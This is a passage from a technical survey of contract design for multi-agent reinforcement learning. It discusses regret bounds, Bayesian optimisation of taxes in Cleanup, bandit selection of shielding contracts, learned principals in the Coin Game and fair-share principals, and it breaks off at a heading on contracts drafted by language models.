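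Having few actions helps with linear contracts too. With n actions and K rounds, *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (2025) gives regret of about the square root of nK, as long as n is no larger than K^(1/3). With four actions, reaching an average loss of 0.1 per round takes about 400 rounds instead of 1,000.

*Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani and Bernasconi, 2026) studies agents that choose between two actions and whose type is a single number, their cost per unit of effort. If that number is unknown but fixed, the principal can estimate it by binary search and then keep offering a contract that tolerates small estimation errors. Regret then grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, K, so reaching an average loss of 0.1 takes about 100 rounds. If an adversary can choose a different type in each round, regret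 again grows as K^(2/3).

### From one agent to a Markov game

If a designer has to test combinations of terms by trial and error, the basic count also applies to Markov games, and a contract with d adjustable terms would take about 1/ε^(d+2) rounds to learn. If each episode counted as one round, the 10,000 episodes in a Cleanup run would be enough for two terms at ε = 0.1, but three terms would take 100,000. This comparison is loose because the theoretical rates describe the worst case, and a well-chosen trigger may make learning easier.

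The agents in a Markov game also have to learn how to respond, so MOCA has them practice for nine tenths of its training.

Results that assume the agent has few actions are hard to apply to sequential play. If the principal pays only for the final outcome, each deterministic policy counts as a separate action in the hidden-action model. An agent with five actions in each of 100 states has 5¹⁰⁰ such policies, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹.

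Learning is also harder when agents can refuse a contract, because a refused offer yields no data on how the group would have played under it. An agent in the hidden-action model can't lose by signing, but an agent in Cleanup may have reason to refuse, since it could pay more for cleaning under the contract than it gains in apples.

Markov games can be easier in one respect, because the contracts of Theorem 3.1 can depend on actions as well as outcomes, so a principal can pay for an action directly. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) uses this in a model with one principal and one learning agent in a changing environment.

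1. For each state and action, the principal estimates the smallest payment that would make the agent choose that action. It does this by binary search, offering a payment for a batch of episodes and checking how often the agent takes the action.
2. The principal then uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to decide which actions to pay for.

Because the principal sees the action, it can search for each payment separately. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 payments. If each lies between 0 and 1, the principal can locate it to within 0.01 by halving the interval seven times. At one batch per halving, 3,500 batches are enough even if the principal tests one payment at a time. A grid over all 500 payments at the same spacing would have about 100⁵⁰⁰ points.

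In Helou's theorem, the average loss of welfare shrinks towards zero if the agent's own regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes and the agent keeps visiting every state. But as written, the regret condition compares the agent with the policy that would be best without payments, so an agent could satisfy it by playing that policy and ignoring every payment. The theorem therefore needs the stronger assumption that the agent does nearly as well as it could given the payments on offer.

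Helou's simulation tests something simpler than the two-step method. An agent moves along a line towards a goal and can take a fast, polluting route or a costly detour that reduces pollution. Helou set a fixed subsidy for the detour in advance, and it raised welfare and reduced pollution.

Helou doesn't include a group of agents or a stage at which they accept or reject the contract. In a group, the payment one agent needs can depend on what the others do. If the others change their behaviour as they learn, the principal may have to search for that payment again.

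## Searching for contract settings from outside the game

MOCA's agents learn the game and the choice of contract in one training run. A designer can also leave that choice out of the game and tune the contract like any other setting:

1. Fix a contract.
2. Train the agents under it until their behaviour settles.
3. Measure welfare.
4. Choose the next contract in light of all the results so far, and repeat.

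*Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Jennings and colleagues, 2019) used this loop to set road tolls. Simulated traffic learned routes through a network of 8 junctions and 13 roads, based on part of London, and the designer changed the tolls only after each round of learning finished. If payments and behaviour change at the same time, there is no general guarantee that either will settle. After 150 rounds, the search had found three roads on which tolls reduced congestion.

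Each trial costs a full training run, so the designer needs a search method that gets by on few trials.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses past trials to predict the results of untested contracts. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which gives each untested contract a predicted welfare and a standard deviation. The model assumes that similar contracts lead to similar welfare, and a function called the kernel sets how quickly the similarity in welfare fades as contracts get further apart.

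Suppose a designer expects welfare of about 200 at any tax rate, with a standard deviation of 50, and then measures 260 at a rate of 0.10. Let ρ be the correlation that the kernel assigns between welfare at the tested rate and at another rate. If the measurement has no noise, the model gives

predicted welfare = 200 + ρ × (260 − 200)

standard deviation = 50 × √(1 − ρ²).

The table uses a common kernel, ρ = exp(−d²/(2 × 0.1²)), where d is the distance between the two rates.

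| Tax rate | ρ | Predicted welfare | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (tested) | 1 | 260 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.88 | 253 | 24 | 6.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.61 | 236 | 40 | 6.8 |
| 0.40 | 0.01 | 201 | 50 | 2.9 |

The designer can choose the next trial using expected improvement, shown in the last column. This is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. The designer would try 0.20 before 0.15, even though 0.20 has lower predicted welfare, because its prediction is more uncertain and the result could exceed it by more.

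With several trials, the same calculation uses matrices. Let z be the vector of measured results minus the prior guess, k the vector of covariances between the new contract x and the tested ones, and M the matrix of covariances among the tested ones plus a noise term. The prediction is the prior guess plus kᵀM⁻¹z, and its variance is the prior variance k(x, x) minus kᵀM⁻¹k. The noise term matters because two training runs under the same contract rarely end with the same welfare.

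The method depends on welfare changing smoothly with the contract. Mguni and colleagues state a theorem that it does in Markov potential games, where a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its own behaviour. But the Public Goods game belongs to that class, and its agents switch from investing nothing to investing everything at a threshold fine. If a search had tried only fines below the threshold, the model's greater uncertainty about higher fines would be the only reason to try them.

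### Contracts that every agent would accept

The best contract for the group may be one that some agent would refuse. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds individual rationality into the search. The principal chooses the agents' payment shares and how many new agents to recruit. Every existing agent must do at least as well as before, and every recruit must get a minimum return. These conditions can only be checked after training, so the search must also predict whether a contract will meet them.

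The standard approach multiplies a contract's expected improvement by the probability that it meets the conditions. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Max-Value Entropy Search* (Perrone, Shcherbatyi and colleagues, 2019) points out that this requires at least one acceptable result to improve on, which the first trials may not produce.

cPMES (Constrained Pareto Maximum Entropy Search), the method of Molina Concha and colleagues, treats the chance of acceptance as an objective in its own right. It fits one Gaussian process to the principal's objective, one to each existing agent's gain from the contract, and one to a yes-or-no indicator of whether all recruits get their minimum. With five existing agents that makes seven models, however many recruits there are. The drawback of the indicator is that it hides the margin, so a contract that leaves recruits just above the minimum looks the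 same as one that leaves them far above it.

In each round, cPMES looks for the Pareto front, which is the set of contracts that no other contract beats on every objective. The simplified example below has two objectives, and the best acceptable contract so far has a welfare of 200.

| Contract | Predicted welfare | Chance that all accept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 0.3 |
| B | 220 | 0.9 |
| C | 210 | 0.8 |

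C drops out because B is better on both counts. If the welfare predictions were exact, the standard approach would score A at 50 × 0.3 = 15 and B at 20 × 0.9 = 18, and try B. cPMES keeps both A and B because the best contract may lie close to the point where somebody starts to refuse.

cPMES multiplies the existing agents' separate probabilities of accepting, so if five agents each have a 90% chance, it calculates a 59% chance that all five accept. That is correct if the prediction errors are independent, but five harvesters who pay the same tax will probably gain or lose together, which would put the true probability closer to 90%.

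To choose from the front, cPMES uses the entropy-based score of Perrone and colleagues. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. Without constraints, the score is

H[P(y)] − E[H[P(y | y\*)]],

where y is the result of the candidate trial, y\* is the best value any contract can reach, and H is entropy. It measures how much the prediction for y would narrow if the designer knew y\*, which equals how much observing y would reveal about y\*. To estimate it, the program draws many possible welfare functions from the Gaussian process and records the best value of each. The constrained version counts only acceptable contracts towards y\* and also credits a trial for what it reveals about acceptability. If the best value is probably between 250 and 300, a contract predicted to reach 100, give or take 10, scores almost nothing.

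In 2024, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues released a longer version under the same title, which compares cPMES with three other search methods. In the first test, the researchers skipped training and assigned each contract a random performance value, so they knew which contract was best. The table shows how far each method fell short of that contract's value on average over five sets of starting trials.

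| Trials | Constrained expected improvement | Entropy score alone | MACE | cPMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,891 | 1,448 | 745 | 1,308 |
| 8 | 1,891 | 686 | 578 | 1,076 |
| 12 | 1,891 | 450 | 578 | 465 |
| 20 | 1,891 | 450 | 578 | 375 |

MACE also searches a Pareto front, but it picks from the front at random. cPMES is lowest after 20 trials but behind both MACE and the plain entropy score after eight, a drawback for a method meant to save trials. The final gap is also small compared with the 95% intervals, which are ±233 for cPMES and ±373 for the entropy score. The comparison leaves out random search, the obvious baseline with so few trials. Molina Concha and colleagues also prove a bound on total regret that grows more slowly than the number of trials, but a long-run bound guarantees little for a search that stops at 20.

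### Five harvesters and up to five cleaners

The second test used Cleanup. The principal starts with five harvesters and can recruit up to five cleaners. A tax takes a share of each harvester's income and splits it equally among the cleaners, regardless of how much each one cleans. Molina Concha and colleagues ran each search for 20 evaluations, 10 of them initial designs, and repeated it with five random seeds.

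The best contract had five cleaners and a tax of 0.04.

| | No recruitment | Five cleaners, tax of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Return per harvester | 30.27 | 49.96 |
| Return per cleaner | – | 0.28 |
| Principal's objective (total reward minus costs) | about 151 | 255.53 |

The 151 is five times the harvester return. Under the contract, the five cleaners together get 1.4 of the gain of about 104, barely more than their minimum acceptable return of zero.

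The search covered only two numbers, the size of the tax and the number of cleaners. A person had already decided that there would be a tax, who would pay it and how the cleaners would share it. If the tax moved in steps of 0.01, there were about 500 possible contracts. The best contract used five cleaners, the most the principal could recruit, so a sixth might have helped.

Recruiting cleaners changes the game as well as the contract. Molina Concha and colleagues restrict each agent to one of two roles, so the baseline has nobody to clean the river, and its apples run out by about step 150. Adding five cleaners would help under almost any payment rule that kept them working. The training curves also suggest that extra cleaners help. At a tax of 0.01, the total reward per episode settles at around 150 with one cleaner and 225 with five. To separate the effect of the contract from that of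 adding cleaners, the researchers would have needed to hold the number of cleaners fixed and compare the tax with other ways of paying them.

Fixed roles also remove the original dilemma, in which any agent can leave the river to eat apples. With a tax of 0.04 and five cleaners, each cleaner gets 0.04/5 = 0.008 for every apple the harvesters eat. An agent free to switch roles would keep 0.96 of each apple it ate, so cleaning would earn it more only if the harvesters ate more than 120 extra apples for each one it gave up. Although cleaners have a reason to join the contract, it would give an agent in ordinary Cleanup little reason to clean.

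It is also unclear which search method found the winning contract. The 2026 version attributes the plotted contracts to cPMES, while the 2024 version says the plot covers all the experiments, which included the other three methods.

High taxes may have done worse partly because agents learn more slowly under them. With one cleaner and a tax of 0.99, total reward had reached about 100 after 35,000 episodes and was still rising. cPMES assumes that trained agents are already playing their best responses, so it would record a lower reward for that contract than the agents might eventually reach. Longer training would fix this, but a search of 20 trials at 35,000 episodes each already takes 700,000 episodes.

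### Choosing from a library during training

A designer with a fixed list of contracts can switch between them within a single run instead of using a separate run for each. This is a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks from several options with unknown payoffs.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a different kind of contract. Each contract is a set of promises about behaviour, one per agent, and moves no reward. The promises are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this always holds". In one game, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. The contract obliges the holders to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, and software blocks any action that would break a promise. The runner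 can then safely go through doors it would otherwise have to avoid.

Before training, a program checks which combinations of promises guarantee safety. In a driving game, it checked 12,001 combinations and certified 22. The bandit rule then chooses among the certified contracts, using each one for a block of 5 or 10 episodes while the agents keep learning.

For each contract, the rule keeps a count N of the blocks that used it and a sum S of their average returns. After every block it multiplies all counts and sums by 0.95, so that old results fade, and adds the new result to the contract just used. Once it has tried every contract, it picks the one with the highest value of

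S/N + β √(log(1 + total of all counts)/N).

The first term is the contract's average return, weighted towards recent blocks. The second is a bonus for contracts with little recent data, and β sets its size. This rule is called discounted UCB (upper confidence bound).

Discounting suits agents that are still learning, but it works poorly with a large library of contracts. The total of all counts levels off at 20, and a contract used once, 50 blocks ago, has a count of 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08. With β = 1, its bonus is about 6.3. If returns lie between 0 and 1, that bonus outweighs any difference in performance, so with several hundred contracts the rule would mostly cycle through the list. Setting β to 0, as Adalat and colleagues did in one of their six games, can make the rule explore too little. Discounting shrinks S and N by the same factor, so an unused contract keeps its old average, and one that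 did badly while the agents were unskilled may never be tried again.

Selection added no noticeable training time, and a run took about an hour or less, not counting the time to build the library. The guarantee covers only safety, and Adalat and colleagues don't prove that the rule settles on the best contract.

A designer could apply the same rule to a library of payment contracts, but would learn less from short blocks of episodes. Blocking an action changes behaviour immediately, whereas agents must learn to respond to a payment before it has any effect. That is unlikely to happen in 5 or 10 episodes unless they have practised under that contract before.

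### Making each trial cheaper

Reusing what agents have already learned can reduce training. The calculation used to find one agent's return at every payment rate in five-agent Cleanup also works here. Ignoring costs, a harvester that keeps 49.96 after a tax rate of 0.04 gathers about 52 apples. If nobody changed their behaviour, harvesters would be better off with recruitment than without it at any tax rate up to about 0.41.

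Successor features extend this calculation from whole episodes to every state and action. For a given policy, the agent learns the expected discounted total of each kind of event from that point on. Multiplying each total by its new payment rate and adding the results gives the policy's value under the new contract. The agent can also combine old policies by taking, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of them. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the combined policy is no worse than the old ones, but it need not be the best policy for the new reward. The designer must also list the relevant events in advance, much as when choosing triggers by hand.

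The method assumes that only the rewards change, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) states explicitly. Recruiting a cleaner breaks this assumption because apples then grow back faster even if the harvesters behave the same way. Even with a fixed group, the other agents adjust to the new contract, which changes the effects of any one agent's actions.

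Another option is to run some trials with less compute, such as a tenth of the usual training. *Multi-Information Source Optimization* (2017) introduced a way to combine quick, biased results with slower ones. *Constrained Bayesian Optimisation with Multiple Information Sources* (Maathuis, De Breuker and colleagues, 2026) extends it to problems with constraints. Its model treats a quick result as the full result plus an error that varies from design to design, and fits a Gaussian process to each part. The search then picks the trial with the most expected information per unit of compute. If a run of 3,500 episodes gave a quarter of the information of one with 35,000, it would give 2.5 times as much information per episode.

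Maathuis and colleagues found that sources that needed less computation helped on synthetic and engineering problems even when they were only weakly correlated with the real target. With contracts, the errors from such sources could be large and systematic. Groups with five cleaners learned more slowly than groups with one, so short training would make hiring one look better. Shorter episodes would be worse still, because apples in this version of Cleanup stay plentiful until about step 50, and cleaners would look useless in a 50-step trial. The model can correct for such errors only with data from some contracts tested in both short and full runs.

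*Reward design in multi-agent systems using successor features* (Park, Molina Concha and colleagues, 2025) combines successor features with multi-source search for the related problem of designing rewards.

Molina Concha and colleagues say agent training is the main bottleneck and suggest a network that produces policies for many contracts at once. MOCA's networks already do something close to this. MOCA uses 10,000 episodes in Cleanup, while one cPMES search uses 700,000, though the two used different algorithms and different versions of the game. MOCA's value estimates are rougher, but a designer could use them as the source that needs less computation and save full training runs for the few contracts that look best.

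## Training a principal to write the payment rule

With the search methods in the previous section, a person chooses the form of the contract. A network that takes in the situation and outputs payments can also learn what should trigger a payment and who should get it.

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), the agents themselves learn the payment rules. Besides its policy, each agent learns a function that takes its own observation and the others' actions and outputs a reward for each other agent. It trains this function by estimating how the rewards would change the others' behaviour and how that would affect its own return. Nobody has to list in advance which events deserve payment. But each agent needs a model of how the others learn, and no contract prevents it from stopping its payments at any time.

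Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a principal instead. With a single agent, each step of the game goes as follows:

1. The principal sees the state and announces a payment for each possible outcome.
2. The agent sees these payments and chooses an action, which the principal can't observe.
3. The action leads to an outcome with some probability. The principal collects the reward for that outcome and makes the payment.
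4. The game moves to a new state that depends on the outcome.

This is the hidden-action model with states added, and payments still can't be negative. The principal commits only to the payments for the current step. Its policy, which sets payments in every state, serves as the contract θ.

### The smallest payment that works

In an example from the paper, the agent can make an effort at a cost of 0.8, which raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9. Success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal. If the principal pays x for success and nothing for failure, effort is at least as good for the agent as no effort when

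0.9x − 0.8 ≥ 0.1x,

which means x must be at least 1.

| Payment for success | Agent's choice | Agent's expected gain | Principal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effort | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | No effort | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Effort | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | Effort | 0.19 | 0.41 |

At a payment of exactly 1, the agent is indifferent and, by assumption, does what the principal prefers. The principal nets 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5, about three times what it gets by paying nothing.

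With more actions and outcomes, a linear program finds the payments. For an action a\* that the principal wants, it minimises the expected payment

Σ P(o | a\*) b(o),

where b(o) is the payment for outcome o and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome under action a. The payments must be zero or more, and for every other action a they must satisfy

Σ P(o | a\*) b(o) + Q(a\*) ≥ Σ P(o | a) b(o) + Q(a).

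Q(a) is the total reward the agent expects from action a, now and later, excluding the current payment. In the example, Q is −0.8 for effort and 0 for no effort. The principal finds the cheapest payment rule that would get the agent to choose each action, then picks the action that gives the principal the most profit after payment, including future profit.

### Working back from the last step

In a longer game, Q(a) includes payments the agent expects in later states, which depend on the principal's policy. Ivanov and colleagues therefore alternate between the two sides:

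1. Start with a principal that pays nothing.
2. Find the agent's best policy given the principal's. This must include a response to every payment the principal might offer in the current state.
3. Find the principal's best policy against that agent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the principal's policy stops changing.

The full example has two steps. Success in the first state leads to a left state and failure to a right state, and both offer the same choice again. The principal pays 1 for success in each of the three states and earns 1 in total.

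One round may not be enough. Suppose we change the example so that success in the right-hand state is worth nothing to the principal, and it never pays there. In the first round, the agent expects no later payments, so the principal must offer 1 in the first state. In the second round, the agent knows that the left-hand state is worth 0.1 to it, so the principal needs to offer only 0.9.

Payments for the last step are correct after one round because the agent has no later payments to misjudge. Payments for the step before that are correct after two rounds, and so on. If the steps are numbered from 0 to T, the algorithm reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. In the modified example, T is 1 and the algorithm takes two rounds.

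A principal that could bind itself in advance might earn more. In the original example, it could commit to never paying in the right-hand state, which would make failure less attractive and reduce the first payment to 0.9. Its total profit would rise from 1 to about 1.06. (The paper gives 1.04, but leaves out the chance that the agent succeeds without effort in the right-hand state.) But an agent that fails through bad luck would then have no reason to make an effort, even though both sides could gain from it. Ivanov and colleagues prefer the subgame-perfect solution partly because learning agents make mistakes, and such threats make those mistakes more harmful to both sides.

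The guarantee requires the game to have a last step. In a counterexample that never ends, the agent's effort moves the game from one state to another, and each move is worth 1.5 to the principal. The principal starts by offering 1.25 for leaving the first state. The agent then expects to be paid whenever it is in that state, so it now needs 1.65 to leave. That is more than the move is worth, so the principal stops paying. Once the agent no longer expects payment there, 1.25 is enough again, so the principal returns to its first offer and the algorithm cycles forever.

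Ivanov and colleagues also claim that each round brings the principal's value estimates closer to equilibrium, so stopping early would still give a partial solution. Their proof treats the update as linear, but the update takes a maximum over contracts, so it isn't linear. The T + 1 result doesn't rely on this claim.

### Learning the payments from experience

The alternating algorithm solves each side's problem exactly, which requires knowing the rules of the game. Deep Q-learning instead uses experience to train a network that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. Ivanov and colleagues use two such networks, one to estimate the agent's Q(a) and the other to estimate what the principal would earn by getting the agent to take each action. At every update, their method solves the linear program with the current estimates and uses the resulting payments to improve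 both networks together, instead of finishing one before starting the other.

The agent's network leaves the current payment out of Q(a). The program can therefore calculate the agent's response to any payment in the current state by adding the expected payment to Q(a), without trying the payment out, as long as the principal keeps to its policy in later states. This avoids much of the practice under different contracts that MOCA needs.

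Ivanov and colleagues first tested this on a project with ten stages. At each stage the agent chooses high or low effort, and earlier outcomes determine which of 1,023 states the project is in. The costs and rewards are random, and the best principal pays for effort in about 60% of the states. After 160,000 steps, or 16,000 episodes, the learned principal's profit was within about 2% of the best possible against an agent that responded perfectly. The principal paid for the right action in about 90% of the states, so most of its errors were probably in states that rarely occur or matter little.

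### Small errors and nudging

As in the earlier one-round example, profit drops sharply when a payment falls just short, so a small error in estimating Q can be expensive. *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks* (Wang, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) addresses such jumps in one-round problems without states. A standard network tends to smooth over a jump, which can easily lead to a payment just below the one that works. The paper introduces networks whose output can also jump, but leaves learning from repeated offers to future work.

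Ivanov and colleagues propose nudging, which is paying enough for the agent to prefer the recommended action by a margin. If each estimate of Q could be wrong by up to E, a margin of 2E is enough. In the example, E = 0.04, so the margin is 0.08. Each extra unit paid for success raises the agent's expected gain from effort by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the payment has to rise by 0.08/0.8 = 0.1. The principal's profit then falls from 0.50 to 0.41.

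Nudging costs more when outcomes are weak evidence of effort. If effort raised the chance of success only from 0.4 to 0.5, the same margin would add 0.8 to the payment.

The agent may also disagree with the principal about what its actions do. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a principal and an agent that hold different models of how actions lead to new states, so the principal has to infer what the agent believes. In the example, suppose the agent thinks effort raises the chance of success only to 0.7. It will then make the effort only if success pays at least 0.8/(0.7 − 0.1) = 1.33, so a payment of 1 is too low. Paying 1.33 leaves the principal a profit of 0.2.

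### Payments to several agents

When there are several agents, Ivanov and colleagues have the principal maximise welfare while paying as little as possible. The principal observes every agent's actions and can pay each agent differently.

The paper illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If the principal pays each agent 1 when both cooperate, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. The principal therefore also promises to pay 2 to an agent that cooperates alone. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting whatever the other agent does, and the principal doesn't have to pay the 2 while both cooperate.

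The principal pays 2 per round to raise welfare from 4 to 6. A contract with a fine of 2 for defecting would get the same result without the principal paying anything, but both agents would have to agree to it.

In a longer game, the exact payment an agent needs depends on how the others will behave in every future state. Ivanov and colleagues simplify this by assuming that every other agent either follows the principal's recommendations for the whole episode or ignores them. The payment for following a recommendation is then the agent's highest Q-value minus its Q-value for the recommended action, which is zero if the agent would choose that action anyway.

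### The Coin Game

In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. Each agent gets a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour. A selfish agent collects both colours, although the group would usually do better if each agent left the other's coins alone.

Ivanov and colleagues used a 7-by-7 grid and 50-step episodes. They trained the principal for a million steps (20,000 episodes) with access to the agents' Q-values. They then fixed the payment rule and trained two new agents from scratch, each learning independently. These agents saw the principal's recommendations and received payments for following them, but the principal had no access to their networks.

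For comparison, a hand-coded rule used outside money to pay each agent an amount equal to a fixed share of the other's reward. A share of 0% leaves the agents selfish, and a share of 100% makes each of them maximise welfare. The researchers set the share so that the rule cost as much as the learned principal.

During training, the learned principal matched the welfare of fully cooperative agents while paying just over 30% of that welfare. The new agents reached nearly the same welfare at about the same cost, and followed the recommendations in 80–90% of states. With the same budget, the fixed share led to much lower welfare.

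Ivanov and colleagues explain that the fixed share pays too much in some states and too little in others. For instance, the blue agent gets about 0.3 when the red agent collects a red coin, even if the blue agent was too far away to take it. If the blue agent is next to the coin and the red agent is far away, a later payment of 0.3 may not be enough to make the blue agent wait.

The hand-coded rule is weaker than the contracts that Christoffersen and colleagues wrote for their games, because no specific action triggers a payment. A designer who knew the Coin Game could make an agent pay the other 0.5 for each coin it takes of the other's colour. The agent would then make a net loss of 0.3 on each such coin, and neither agent would pay anything as long as both left those coins alone. The experiment didn't include a rule like this, so it doesn't show that learned payments beat a well-chosen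 trigger. It does show that payments suited to each state can achieve more than a uniform share on the same budget, and that a principal can learn them without a trigger written by a designer.

The method did worse on a 3-by-3 grid with episodes of 20 steps. During training, payments of about 30% of welfare again seemed to be enough, but the new agents did not reach the best welfare and did no better than under the fixed share. They had found policies that earned 5–10% more than following the recommendations. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that their simplified model of the other agents' behaviour was the cause.

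After seeing the agents deviate, the researchers raised the payments by 10% of welfare. The new agents then reached the best welfare and followed about 90% of the recommendations instead of 80%. The fixed share still fell short when its budget was raised by the same amount. The training results alone gave no sign of the problem, so a designer would probably have to train test agents for a new game too.

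### What the principal needs

The learned rule is far more expressive than handwritten one-number contracts. If the 7-by-7 grid has one coin at a time and the coin and agents are on different squares, there are 49 × 48 × 47 × 2 = 221,088 possible states, and the principal can set different payments in each. It learned these payments from about five steps of experience per state. That was enough because networks carry over what they learn between similar states, and the program calculates each payment from the agents' Q-values instead of testing whole contracts.

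Access to those Q-values is a strong requirement if the agents belong to different owners. The finished rule worked on agents whose networks the principal couldn't read, but those agents had the same rewards as the ones the principal trained with. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a discontinuous network could learn the principal's payoffs directly, without the agents' private information, but they didn't test this.

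The principal also needs outside money. In the earlier game with two farms on a stream, it couldn't charge the downstream farm, so it would have to pay the upstream farm 190 itself to raise welfare by 10. In the Coin Game, the principal valued one unit of welfare at ten units of payment. With the same weights, it would value the farms' gain at 100, which is less than the 190 payment, so it would leave the water allocation unchanged.

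The principal doesn't need the agents' consent to pay them. Payments can't be negative, so an offer can't make the agent that receives it worse off. But an agent can be worse off because of what the principal pays others to do. Under the scheme of Christoffersen and colleagues, that agent could veto such a contract.

### One share for every agent

Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, train a principal that sets only one number at each step, the share each agent keeps of its output. The principal takes the rest. The share can change with the state but is the same for all agents, even though some are more skilled and produce more. Taking an action has a fixed cost, and an agent that refuses the contract produces nothing and avoids that cost.

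The principal and the agents learn at the same time, using PPO. The principal learns more slowly, because otherwise it could cut the share to zero before the agents had learned to refuse.

Tłuczek and colleagues compare several principals. The greedy principal maximises its own profit. The fixed principal always lets agents keep two thirds of the output, which would give equal shares to the principal and two equally skilled agents. The variance-regularised principal maximises its profit minus λ times the variance in wealth among the three parties. Its objective includes profit because minimising variance alone could leave everyone with nothing.

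The table gives the Coin Game results, averaged over five runs. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, so 1 means everyone has the same wealth.

| Principal | Welfare | Equality | Wealth of the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3.4 | 0.200 | −0.2 |
| Fixed share of 2/3 | 45.5 | 0.947 | 11.2 |
| Variance-regularised, λ = 1 | 45.5 | 0.992 | 14.7 |

The greedy principal left the agents with too little reason to act, and production collapsed. The variance-regularised principal made the poorest party about 30% better off than the fixed share did, but welfare, which here includes the principal's wealth, was the same.

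Welfare was 44.6 without a principal, so the contracts did little to improve cooperation. A constant share can't change which coins an agent prefers, because it reduces the value of both colours by the same proportion. To discourage an agent from taking the wrong coin, the principal would have to lower the share just as the agent was about to take that coin, and the cut would apply to the other agent too.

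The near-perfect equality may also hold only on average. A score of 0.992 means the three parties' wealth differs by only about half a point, but the paper reports a variance of 13.7, or a standard deviation of 3.7. Both figures can be right if the variance comes from individual episodes and the equality score from averages over many. Single episodes would then be much less equal than a score of 0.992 would indicate.

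Tłuczek and colleagues also tested Gather-Trade-Build, in which two agents collect resources and either trade them or build houses.

| Principal | Welfare | Equality | Wealth of the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 134.5 | 0.854 | 17.7 |
| Fixed share of 2/3 | 180.7 | 0.917 | 38.3 |
| Variance-regularised, λ = 0.1 | 306.4 | 0.913 | 75.5 |
| Variance-regularised, λ = 1 | 152.3 | 0.922 | 33.1 |
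| Variance-regularised, λ = 1.5 | 173.7 | 0.875 | 32.4 |

The learned share did far better than the fixed one with λ = 0.1, but its results varied widely between the five runs. With the other two values of λ, it produced lower welfare than the fixed share.

A single share is easy to learn if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a principal chose among 21 shares for an agent that solved maths problems with language models. The agent was no longer learning. After 3,000 episodes, or about 143 per share, the principal had settled on a share close to the theoretical best.

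### Why the two Coin Game studies can't be compared

Both studies use a version of the Coin Game, but they changed it in different ways and measured different things.

| | Separate payments | One share |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Outside the game | The agents' own output |
| What welfare includes | The agents' rewards, without payments | The wealth of the agents and the principal, after costs |
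| Differences between agents | Colour only | Colour and skill |
| Cost of acting | None | A fixed cost per step |
| Principal's aim | High welfare at low cost | Its own profit, with or without a penalty for inequality |

The two studies' scores therefore cannot be compared. Neither study ran the other's principal, so it is unclear how much welfare is lost by using one share instead of separate payments.

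### One network for many games

The principals above each learn a rule for a single game. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) trains one network to write contracts for many games. Each game has one round and two agents, each with 2 to 16 actions. The network takes the agents' costs, the outcome probabilities and the principal's rewards as input, and outputs a payment to each agent for each outcome.

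A second network, trained beforehand, predicts how the agents will play under the contract. The program calculates how a small change in a payment would change that prediction and uses the result to improve the contracts.

The predictions are correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains much by disobeying. In the coarse version, agents must decide whether to obey before they see the recommendation. Thoma and colleagues checked the contracts with a solver that calculates these equilibria almost exactly.

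| Equilibrium | Principal's gain, as predicted | Principal's gain, as solved | Contracts that did no harm, as solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 | 52% |
| Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 | 75% |

The gain is measured relative to offering no contract. For correlated equilibria, four fifths of the predicted gain disappeared, and almost half the contracts left the principal worse off than paying nothing. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the contract network may exploit errors in the prediction network, and that further training the prediction network on the games the contract network produces could help.

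The contracts are still useful as starting points. Improving each one with a local search of 400 evaluations raised the solved gains to 0.29 and 0.52. This search takes little computation only because the solver can evaluate a contract without training any agents. Computation also grows with the number of joint actions. The largest games here have 256, far fewer than a single step of five-agent Cleanup.

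## Contracts drafted by language models

A language model can read the rules of a game and write a contract for it before anyone has played. It has learned from text that people who share a river need someone to clean it, so it doesn't need trial and error to discover that paying for cleaning helps. It can also read a contract and judge whether a player has kept to it. The contract space can then include anything expressible in a programming language or ordinary English, because nobody has to explore it one contract at a time.

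Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers prompted but did not train in the game. These experiments test how well models draft and follow contracts using general knowledge, but not whether reinforcement learners would find good behaviour under the same contracts.

### Dividing the ore in Minecraft

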